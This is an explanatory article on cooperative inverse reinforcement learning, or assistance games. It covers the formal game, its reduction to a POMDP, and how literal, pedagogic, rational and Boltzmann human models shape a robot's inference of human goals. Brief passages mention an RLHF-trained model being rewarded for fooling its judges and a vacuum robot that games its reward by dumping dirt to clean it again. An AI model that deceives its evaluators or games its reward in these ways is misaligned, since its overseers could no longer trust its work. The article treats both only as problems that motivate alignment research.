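# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the choice of a human model

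## What is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that pursue the same goal when only the person knows what it is. The model is a game between two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" means any machine that acts, including a chatbot. Both players receive the same reward, and a reward parameter, θ (theta), determines what earns it. The human knows θ, and the robot has to work it out from her actions.

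Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to act on what people want when they are bad at writing it down. In an example they borrow from a standard textbook, a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. Later papers mostly call the same game an assistance game. Fern and colleagues (2014) had earlier modeled a machine that helps a person whose goal it cannot see, but they treated the person as part of the environment, so in their model she has no reason to teach the machine.

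### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two flaws

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what the machine does, and the machine searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine instead watches a person act, assumes that she acts well, and looks for a reward function that would explain her behaviour. The machine only observes, and the person acts as if it were not there.

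Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Some early algorithms picked one of them by a rule of thumb, while Bayesian versions give every candidate a probability. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applies a version of inverse reinforcement learning to language models. The procedure uses example answers to infer a reward based on a small set of features that a practitioner has chosen and can inspect.

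An obvious way to use IRL for alignment is to have an AI watch humans, infer their reward function and adopt it as its own. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* describes a very naive version that people in the field once considered, which was to take a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, run IRL on it to recover a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximise that function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the basic idea.

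The first problem is easy to fix. If a person's behaviour in the morning shows that she wants coffee, a robot that adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself rather than for her. The robot should instead have a fixed objective, to maximise reward *for the human*, so that what it learns about her only makes it better at that.

The second, deeper problem is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, and efficient performance is often poor teaching. Someone who wants a robot to make coffee should explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, and warn it about leaving the pot on the hot plate. The robot might ask what a button does, or try to make a cup and fail. IRL can't represent any of this, because it assumes that the robot only observes and that the person acts without trying to teach it.

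### The game

In CIRL, the human and the robot are both players in a game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small example in which the two make office supplies and the robot does not know how much the human values paperclips relative to staples.

| Element | What it is | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible states of the world | how many paperclips and staples she owns, and the round number |
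| $A^H$ | the human's actions | make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| $A^R$ | the robot's actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| $T$ | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | the new items join the stock and the round number goes up |
| $\Theta$ | the possible values of θ, which stays the same throughout the game | any number from 0 to 1 |
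| $R$ | the shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples earn $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$ |
| $P_0$ | the prior: the probability of each starting state and θ, known to both players | every θ is equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | at $\gamma = 1$ the robot's later output counts in full |

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from the prior. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. In each time step, both players look at the current state and choose an action. Both receive the reward that $R$ assigns to those actions under the true θ, each sees what the other did, and $T$ produces the next state. In the office-supplies game, the players instead take turns. The human demonstrates in the first round, and the robot works alone in the second.

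Other papers change the timing. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first in every step and the robot sees her action before it responds. The human still knows the reward function and the robot does not.

Teaching and learning both follow from the shared reward, though the definition mentions neither. The human's action earns reward directly, and it also changes what the robot believes about θ and therefore what the robot does next, which earns her reward too. In the office-supplies game, she makes two items while the robot makes 90 or 100, so most of her reward depends on what the robot has learned about θ. She therefore has a reason to signal clearly even if another action would earn slightly more at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting like an expert who works alone is in general not her best policy. The robot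 has a reason to learn because its reward also depends on θ, and knowing more about θ lets it choose actions that earn more.

The shared reward also distinguishes CIRL from the principal–agent problem and from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the principal–agent problem, which economists use to study employers and employees, the employee has desires of her own and the employer must design incentives around them. The robot in CIRL has no desires beyond the shared reward, so the only thing that can go wrong between the players is that one of them lacks information. In RLHF, a dominant way of training chatbots, people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they prefer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF can reward a model for fooling its judges. An assistant in an assistance game gains nothing by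 fooling the human, since its payoff depends on the true θ and not on her opinion of its work.

### What the robot has to remember

A policy in this game may depend on everything that a player has seen so far. An optimal policy pair is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the most expected reward. The general problem of finding such policies for cooperating agents who each see different things is complete for the complexity class NEXP, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

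Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player problem into a standard one-player problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the player acts step by step. Each action earns reward and moves the world to a new state, but the player sees only part of that state.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator that sees the world state and all past actions, as both players do, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a table that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator wrote the table, so once it sees her action, it can rule out every θ for which the table lists a different action.

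The hidden state of this one-player problem is a world state together with a value of θ, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ of them. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. But with three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has to choose among $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ tables at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the reduced problem may still be very challenging.

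The reduction also means that the robot needs to track only the current state of the world and its belief about θ. In a POMDP, the decision-maker can discard the history and keep only a probability for each hidden state. The robot can do the same in CIRL because future states and rewards depend only on the present state, θ and what the players do from now on. If two histories leave the robot in the same state with the same belief, every plan has the same expected reward after either one, so the robot gains nothing by telling them apart.

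The robot updates the belief by Bayes' rule each time the human acts:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \;\propto\; P(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta).$$

The factor $P(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ is the likelihood, the probability that a human with that θ would take the action the robot just saw. The new belief is the posterior.

### Acting on the mean

Suppose the human has finished demonstrating and the robot now works alone, so it will get no more evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot should then act as if θ equaled the mean of its belief.

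In the office-supplies game the reason takes one line. A robot that is unsure of θ expects $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples to earn

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta]\,p + (1-\mathbb{E}[\theta])\,q,$$

and only the mean appears in that expression. However wide the belief is, its spread has dropped out. Say that the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher. The robot starts with all values equally likely and sees her make two staples. Its posterior is then uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples promise $90 \times 5/6 = 75$, fifty of each promise 50, and ninety paperclips promise 15, so the robot makes staples.

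The shortcut works only if the reward is linear in θ. Suppose θ is the shelf where the human wants a box, only the right shelf earns a reward, and the robot believes it is either shelf 1 or shelf 3, with equal probability. The mean is shelf 2, where the box is certain to earn nothing. With a reward like this, the robot has to average each action's reward over its belief instead of planning with the mean. The shortcut also works only if observation is over. While the human is still acting, the robot may do better to wait or ask, because its actions now can affect what it will know later.

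### Where a human model enters

The figure of 1/6 depends on the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3. With other thresholds, the same two staples would have been evidence for something else, and the robot knew the thresholds only because the example supplied them. Similarly, the coordinator in the proof could interpret the human's action because it had written her table.

The optimal policy pair is what the team could achieve if both players agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. In practice, no one writes a real person's policy, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption that designers can program both players "clearly infeasible in reality". Even players who share a goal can fail to coordinate, because a game can have several optimal pairs. For example, if a human can press a red or a blue button without losing any reward, red might mean tea and blue coffee, or the reverse.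 Either code works perfectly if both players use it, but if the human uses one and the robot uses the other, the human will get the wrong drink every time. The 2016 paper leaves this coordination problem to future work.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study players who meet over many rounds, with a value of θ for each round that only the human sees. They separate the computational difficulty (there are exponentially many policy pairs) from the difficulty of coordinating when each player learns on its own. Their learning rules bring the average reward close to at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed policy pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists think are distinct turn out to be equal.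 But the guarantee applies only when the human follows her learning rule too, and that rule has her run an optimisation over all her past preferences in every round. The result is a clear advance on the 2016 work in showing what is possible in principle, but it does not establish what a robot should assume about somebody who follows no such rule.

So most work designs only the robot. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) explicitly assume control over one of the two agents and take the other's way of responding as given. The designer writes down a human model, which is a policy describing how a person with a given θ is assumed to choose her actions. The robot then computes a best response, the policy that earns the most reward against that fixed human policy. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that once the human policy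 is fixed, finding a best response is again a single-agent POMDP, but without an imaginary coordinator.

The human model in that POMDP predicts what the human will do next and supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that the belief update depends on the whole human policy, not just the observed action, because what an action reveals about one θ depends on how often the human would have taken it under every other θ. In the building task of *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the robot knows neither its partner's target structure nor her decision rule, and it cannot update its belief about the target until it has a model of how she behaves.

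Ordinary IRL corresponds to one of many possible human models. If the designer assumes that the expert acts as though she were alone, the robot's best response is to run IRL while she demonstrates and then act on the mean of its belief about the reward.

A literal human pursues the objective directly and ignores what the robot will infer from her actions. She is the kind of expert assumed in ordinary IRL, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call her "solipsistic".

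A noisily rational human, also called a Boltzmann human, chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{its value})$, so she favours good actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The rationality parameter β sets the strength of this preference. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, her behaviour approaches that of a rational human, who always takes an action of highest value.

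A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to teach the robot about θ. She may take a less direct route to her goal, or give up a little reward, if that makes the goal easier to recognise.

These descriptions overlap, because noise concerns how reliably she picks the action she rates highest, while "literal" and "pedagogic" describe how she rates actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) models both the literal and the pedagogic human as noisy in its experiments. Milli and Dragan also call a robot literal if it interprets actions as those of a literal human, and pedagogic if it interprets them as those of a pedagogic human. Other papers call the pedagogic robot pragmatic.

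### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

For most of their history, assistance games were very small, with around ten or fewer possible values of θ and tasks such as collecting lemons on a grid. Laidlaw and colleagues applied them to the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Here θ specifies every block of the finished house, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Their algorithm trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the person's next action, then plans ahead using those predictions. Study participants rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than when building alone.

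The same paper sketches how the method could replace RLHF in the training of language models. Chat messages would be the actions and written task descriptions would be the values of θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge stands in for the true reward, the protection against deception would be only as good as the judge. No one had built such a system when Laidlaw and colleagues proposed it.

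Recent examples in robotics are modest. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac test their method on a simulated task in which a human and a robot stack blocks into one of two Tetris shapes. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, the partners take turns placing parts and can send each other messages.

Work on conversation has come closer to the sketch for language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a "conversational assistance game" for software assistants that must decide whether to ask the user a question or proceed with the task. The user's intent is θ, and the reward includes a penalty for the trouble of reading questions, typing answers and putting up with wrong actions. To solve the game, the designers again fix a policy for the user. In their experiments, a language model plays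 the user, prompted with the true or supposed intent. They note that the assistant will help actual users only if this simulated user is reasonably realistic.

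## Why does the robot's model of human action matter?

The human model matters because it supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule. For two candidate values, θ₁ and θ₂, the rule is easiest to read as a statement about odds:

$$\frac{b_{\text{new}}(\theta_1)}{b_{\text{new}}(\theta_2)} = \frac{P(a^H \mid s, \theta_1)}{P(a^H \mid s, \theta_2)} \times \frac{b_{\text{old}}(\theta_1)}{b_{\text{old}}(\theta_2)}.$$

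The last factor was fixed before the human acted, so her action affects the belief only through the ratio of likelihoods. If the model makes the observed action twice as probable as it really is under every θ, the errors cancel in the ratio and the belief is still correct.

### Grass and pavement

To illustrate the problem, Milli and Dragan describe a person showing a robot the way to a goal. She can cross the grass or keep to the pavement, and the two routes are equally good. The robot knows that the pavement is fine to walk on but has to work out whether the grass is too. Suppose it starts with even odds that the grass is fine.

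If the grass is fine, a literal human takes each route half the time, since both give her the same reward. A pedagogic human always takes the grass, because that is the only way to show the robot that it is fine. If the grass is off limits, both humans keep to the pavement.

| Probability that she takes the pavement | Grass is fine | Grass is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1/2 | 1 |
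| Pedagogic human | 0 | 1 |

Now she takes the pavement. The literal robot uses the first row:

$$P(\text{fine} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + 1 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

The pedagogic robot uses the second row and gets 0, because under its model anyone who could have used the grass would have done so. (If she had crossed the grass, both robots would have been certain that it was fine.)

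Each robot draws the right conclusions about the human it was built for. If the pedagogic robot meets a literal human, its inference is too strong, because she may have picked the pavement at random and the robot treats her choice as proof of a ban. The robot makes this mistake in a quarter of all cases, since the grass is fine half the time and she then takes the pavement half the time. More evidence doesn't help, because a probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied by any likelihood. If she crosses the grass the next day, her action is impossible under the only hypothesis the robot has left, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. A little noise in the model prevents this. If the pedagogic robot allowed a 1% chance that she takes the pavement when the grass is fine, its posterior probability that the grass is fine would be about 1% instead of 0, and a single walk across the grass would correct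 it.

If the literal robot meets a pedagogic human, it infers too little from her actions. When she keeps to the pavement because the grass is off limits, the robot still assigns a probability of 1/3 to the grass being fine to walk on. This error shrinks with repetition, since after $n$ walks on the pavement the probability is $1/(1+2^n)$, which is 1/5 after two walks and about one in a thousand after ten. Milli and Dragan also prove, under conditions on how the players respond to each other, that a team whose robot infers too much never does better than a team whose robot infers too little.

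### Wrong beliefs and wrong actions

A wrong posterior does no harm if the robot would have done the same thing with the right one. Say that the robot now has to deliver a parcel. Crossing the grass earns 1 if the grass is fine and costs $c$ if it is off limits, while the pavement earns nothing. With a probability $p$ that the grass is fine, crossing is worth $p - (1-p)c$ on average, so the robot should cross if

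$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

At $c = 1$ the threshold is 1/2. The literal robot, at 1/3, and the pedagogic robot, at 0, are both below it, so both take the pavement and the difference between them has no effect. At $c = 1/4$ the threshold falls to 1/5, so the literal robot crosses and the pedagogic robot doesn't. A literal robot with a pedagogic human then walks over grass that she had carefully avoided, losing 1/4. A pedagogic robot with a literal human gives up a crossing worth 1/6 on average.

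At $c = 1/2$ the threshold is exactly 1/3, and a tiny error in the human model can change the robot's action. If a literal human takes the pavement 49% of the time when the grass is fine, the correct posterior is 0.329 and the robot should stay off the grass. A robot that assumed 51% would cross. But this close to the threshold the two actions are worth almost the same, so the wrong one loses less than 0.01. In this problem the average loss is never more than $(1+c)$ times the error in the posterior. A small error in belief can therefore easily change what the robot does, but it causes a large loss only if the stakes are very high.

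A human model that is nearly right can still make the robot badly wrong about θ. Suppose the model gives a rare action a probability of 1 in 1,000 under θ₁ and 1 in 10,000 under θ₂, and the true figures are the other way round. The model's predictions are off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but if the human takes that action, the robot multiplies the odds on θ₁ by ten when it should have divided them by ten. Small errors can also accumulate. If each of fifty actions moves the odds 10% too far in the same direction, the final odds are wrong by a factor of about 117.

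A model that predicts people better does not always help a robot infer θ better. Milli and Dragan prove this with a toy data set that has two values of θ and three possible actions. Under both of the models they compare, two of the actions reveal θ and the third is ambiguous. When the third action occurs, the more predictive model gives even odds between the two values of θ. The less predictive model gives odds of two to one in favour of θ₂, which match the odds in the data.

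In this example, the worse model outperforms the better one partly because the robot's prior is wrong. The robot starts with even odds although θ₂ is twice as common as θ₁ in the data, and the worse model happens to compensate for this error. With the right prior, the better model would perform better. Between two imperfect models, however, the same reversal can happen even if the prior is right, because a model's predictive score depends partly on how accurately it captures the overall frequency of each action, which doesn't help the robot tell one θ from another.

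### Nearly right models and nearly right estimates

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about how errors in the human model affect reward inference. Their robot picks the single value θ̃ under which its model makes the recorded actions most probable, rather than keeping a posterior. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and the probability the model assigns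 it. The divergence is zero if the two probabilities always agree.

The discouraging theorem covers any problem with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. Take any human model, any set of recorded actions and any ε above zero. There is then a possible human whose divergence from the model is below ε in every state and for every θ, and whose most likely action in each recorded state is the recorded one, but for whom the robot's estimate is badly wrong:

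$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 > \tfrac12 \sup_{\theta, \theta'} \|\theta - \theta'\|^2.$$

Here θ* is the true value, and the right-hand side is half the largest squared error that is possible at all.

The proof constructs a hypothetical human to fit the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues start from the robot's own model and choose a θ* far from the value the robot will infer. For that θ* alone, they add a tall, very thin spike of probability at each recorded action. In their example, actions run from 0 to 1, and a higher θ makes higher actions more rewarding. The hypothetical human has a θ close to 0 but greatly overvalues a very narrow range of actions near 1. The robot sees one action from that range and infers that θ is close to 1.

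The spikes must be thin to keep the divergence small, so this human almost never takes the actions the data set records. Those actions are "most likely" only in the sense that the probability density peaks there, and the chance that she lands on a spike shrinks along with ε. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and don't expect it to be common in practice. They are right that the theorem describes an unusual data set more than a typical one.

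The encouraging theorem averages over the data that the human would actually produce. It needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Plotted against θ, the logarithm of an action's probability must have a single peak and must curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$ (a new constant, unrelated to the cost of walking on the grass). Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \times (\text{average divergence in the states she visits}).$$

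Hong and colleagues assume the condition both for the human's real policy and for the robot's model. With unlimited data it is enough that the model satisfies it, and the argument is short. Let $K(\theta)$ be the average divergence between how she acts and how the model has a person with parameter θ act. The robot picks the θ̃ at which $K$ is lowest. Because of the curvature,

$$K(\theta^*) \ge K(\tilde\theta) + \frac{c}{2}\|\theta^* - \tilde\theta\|^2,$$

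and since $K(\tilde\theta)$ can't be negative, the squared error is at most $2K(\theta^*)/c$. This is good news for designers, who can check the curvature of a model they wrote themselves but not the curvature of a person.

The bound is on the *squared* error, so a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the maximum error it guarantees. The constant $c$ reflects how much the person's actions reveal about θ. If people with quite different values of θ behave almost alike, $c$ is close to zero and the bound is too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also write that refining the human model will improve the learned reward monotonically, but they prove only that the upper bound on the error falls as the model improves. The error itself can rise while staying below that bound.

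Log-concavity seems reasonable for simple preferences. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't turn her towards vanilla. But Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem that violates it, in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6 and a bad one in between. If a robot sees her go up, two separate ranges of θ fit what it saw, and a slight change in the human model can move its estimate from one range to the other.

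They also work out the bound for particular biases. If the robot assumes a discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ and the human uses $\gamma^*$, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This is linear in the bias, but the constant is enormous. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the divergence may be as large as 667. If the robot already knows that θ is between 1 and 4, as in their grid experiments, the theorem adds nothing unless $c$ is above about 150.

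The experiments are more reassuring than the constants, because in all of them the error in θ shrank along with the divergence, without sudden jumps. In the grid experiments, a simulated person chooses between a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal worth θ, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of slipping. Some of the simulated people underestimate the chance of slipping, and others are short-sighted. In the second set, simulated pilots land a spacecraft on a pad whose position is θ, and they either misjudge their engines or have not finished learning to fly.

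Hong and colleagues then had ten people fly a simplified version. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights. As they mixed more of this policy into the robot's near-optimal model, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. But θ is a single number in all these tests, and the mixing moves the model in a straight line towards the truth. A designer revising a model by guesswork wouldn't know that direction.

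Larger errors in the model can make the robot much worse at inferring what a person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and compared a robot that knew the kind with one that always assumed a Boltzmann human. On random decision problems and a driving task, the wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the irrationality did. In one grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the reward at the bottom, so she goes there. The robot that assumes a Boltzmann human concludes that this reward can't be much smaller than the one at the top, which she never considered.

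### When many reward functions fit

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one θ fits the human's behaviour best. But if the robot considers every possible reward function, many will fit equally well, and it may settle on any of them. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when all of them are good enough, given unlimited data. They count an inferred reward function as good enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters if the robot can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

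The last of the three human models studied is a "maximum causal entropy" human, who gives up some reward to keep her choices random.

| Robot's model | Real humans for whom it still finds the right optimal policies | Real humans for whom it still finds the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | only those who fit the model exactly | none, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | any who take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann humans with any β |
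| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | the same kind of human with any weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model does well in the middle column because the robot can infer the best action from how often the human takes each action, even if it may misjudge how much better that action is. This inference fails when the human's most frequent action is not a best one, as with the short-sighted person in the grid. It also fails when the human is teaching. When the grass is fine, the pedagogic human takes it every time although the pavement is just as good, and a Boltzmann robot that considered every reward function would conclude that she prefers grass. Milli and Dragan's robots can't make this mistake because neither of their two hypotheses includes a preference for grass.

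*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes the 2022 theorems as showing that a wrong model of the human almost always produces a wrong reward function. This is fair if the reward function must rank all policies correctly, but too pessimistic if it only has to identify the optimal policies, at least for the Boltzmann model.

Neither standard is met if the assumed discount factor or the model of how actions change the world is wrong. In 2022, Skalse and Abate supposed that if the assumed discount factor was close to the true one, the inferred reward would be similar to the true reward. In 2024, they showed that this is not guaranteed.

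Measuring how sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to a wrong model of human action requires a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticize Hong and colleagues for using the ordinary distance between the reward values. Doubling all of a person's rewards can move the values a long way without changing what she wants, and if the rewards are tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are close together. Skalse and Abate's own measure runs from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies alike, to 1, for those that rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

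For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the truth by this measure if and only if the human always acts exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of hers. If the model has the wrong discount factor, even slightly, this condition fails for every ε below 0.5 unless actions have no influence on what happens next. The same is true if the model is wrong about how actions change the world.

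Suppose, for example, that a reward function gives a reward of 980 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the penalty is equivalent to 980 at the moment of entry, so it cancels the reward and the two have no effect on behaviour. A robot that assumes the human's discount factor is 0.98 therefore can't tell a reward function that includes them from one that doesn't. But if her discount factor is really 0.97, the penalty is equivalent to only 970, and each visit would be worth 10 to her under the reward function that includes them. If the reward and penalty were a thousand times larger, each visit would be worth 10,000, which would outweigh everything else she cares about. Bringing the assumed discount factor closer to the real one doesn't help, because a larger reward and penalty can cancel the improvement.

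A second theorem covers small errors of any kind in the observed behaviour. Given such errors, no human model that varies continuously with the reward, as the Boltzmann model does, can guarantee an error in the inferred reward below the maximum of 1. Suppose a Boltzmann human with β = 1 values tea at 0.01 more than coffee. She picks tea 50.25% of the time. If she valued coffee at 0.01 more, she would pick tea 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the observed behaviour is enough to reverse the preference the robot infers. The harm is small in this case, because the wrong drink lowers her reward by only 0.01, but the error measure ignores how much she cares.

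For the same small mistake about discounting, Hong and colleagues have a bound that shrinks to zero, while Skalse and Abate have no guarantee. Both results are correct. The toll does damage only if the robot considers reward functions with very large rewards or penalties for entering and leaving a room. In the grids of Hong and colleagues, only the value of the goal is unknown, so no value of θ includes a toll. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of reward functions could remove some of their negative results, and that their analysis is worst-case, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. A prior that makes enormous tolls very improbable would also help. However, the true reward has to be in the set, and a designer who restricts θ to protect against a wrong human model may leave out what the person wants.

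Another remedy is to gather more varied evidence. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the robot choose the conditions under which an expert demonstrates, for example by changing the friction of the objects she handles. Rewards in their setting depend only on the state and the action, so a toll has to be expressed through each action's probability of leading into the room. Changing those probabilities stops the toll from cancelling, so it affects her behaviour. The robot first tries every available condition, then picks those that reveal most about the parts of θ it is least sure of. If the expert departs from the assumed model, for instance because her choices are noisier than the robot thinks, the guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to how suboptimal she is. This result is closer to the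 optimism of Hong and colleagues, and it relies on a similar restriction, that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a bound of the same type for robots that learn from human feedback and can't see the full state of the world. The bias in the learned reward shrinks with the square root of the error in the robot's belief about that state. However, the bound accounts for error in the model of the world and assumes that the model of how people choose is correct.

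All of these theorems treat the human's policy as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and infers the reward of someone who is still learning how to get what she wants, so the same reward parameter θ produces different behaviour in her first week and her tenth.

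## What do the rational and noisy models assume?

The simplest human models start from the value of each action. Let $Q_\theta(s,a)$ be the total reward that a person with reward parameter θ can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well from then on. The models differ in how they turn these values into action probabilities.

### Three formulas

A rational human takes a best action, and if several tie, designers usually assume that she picks one of them at random. With $A^*$ for the set of best actions in state $s$ under θ,

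$$P_{\text{rational}}(a \mid s,\theta) = \begin{cases} 1/|A^*| & \text{if } a \text{ is in } A^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An epsilon-greedy human does the same most of the time, but with a small probability ε she picks at random from all the available actions:

$$P_{\varepsilon}(a \mid s,\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{rational}}(a \mid s,\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}.$$

A Boltzmann human can also take any action, but the worse an action is, the less often she takes it:

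$$P_{\beta}(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a'))}.$$

In the office-supplies game, the human makes two items. A paperclip is worth θ to her, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The table compares a human who strongly prefers staples with one who barely prefers them, counting only the items the human makes herself. Each cell gives the figures for making two staples, one of each, and two paperclips, in that order.

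| | Strong preference (θ = 0.1) | Weak preference (θ = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her | 1.8, 1, 0.2 | 1.1, 1, 0.9 |
| Probability if she is rational | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Probability if she is epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Probability if she is Boltzmann (β = 1) | 0.61, 0.27, 0.12 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 |

If a robot assumes that the human is rational, a single mistake can permanently mislead it. Suppose a person with θ = 0.1 makes two staples nineteen times and then, by mistake, two paperclips. Two staples are a best choice only if θ is at most 0.5, and two paperclips only if it is at least 0.5, so this record has zero likelihood under every value of θ except 0.5. The robot concludes that she is exactly indifferent between staples and paperclips, and seeing her make more staples won't change that conclusion.

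Under the rational model, the robot also can't distinguish values of θ that share a best action. Anyone with a θ below 0.5 is certain to make two staples, so the likelihood ratio between any two such values is 1, and the robot learns no more from twenty demonstrations than from one. But it needs to know whether θ is below 4/9, because its own best output is ninety staples if so and fifty of each item if θ is between 4/9 and 1/2.

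The epsilon-greedy model fixes only the first problem. It gives every action a nonzero probability, so one pair of paperclips no longer outweighs nineteen pairs of staples. But an action that is 1.6 worse than the best action is exactly as probable as one that is 0.1 worse, so the robot still learns which action is best but not how much better it is.

Under the Boltzmann model, the robot can infer how much a mistake matters to her from how often she makes it. If she makes paperclips almost as often as staples, she can't care much about the difference. *Human irrationality* proves an extreme version of this. In some problems with a single state and two actions, a rational human's policy reveals nothing about θ, while a Boltzmann human's policy identifies it exactly, however many values θ can take. But the proof assumes the robot knows her whole policy, including the exact probabilities. A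 robot that sees only her actions has to estimate those probabilities, and telling 0.37 from 0.36 takes thousands of observations.

### The cost of a wrong β

The Boltzmann model needs a value for β, which controls how much the robot infers from each action. Suppose a person has one of two goals and can take one of two actions, and each goal makes the matching action worth one unit more than the other. She takes the action that matches her goal with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+1)$ and the other with probability $1/(e^\beta+1)$. Each action the robot observes therefore multiplies the odds of the matching goal by $e^\beta$, which adds β to the log-odds.

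Now she takes three actions that favour goal A and two that favour goal B. The two actions for B cancel two of the actions for A, leaving one factor of $e^\beta$ in favour of A. If the robot starts with even odds and assumes β = 1, it ends with odds of about 2.7 to 1 on goal A, a probability of 73%. If it assumes β = 5, the odds are about 148 to 1, or 99.3%.

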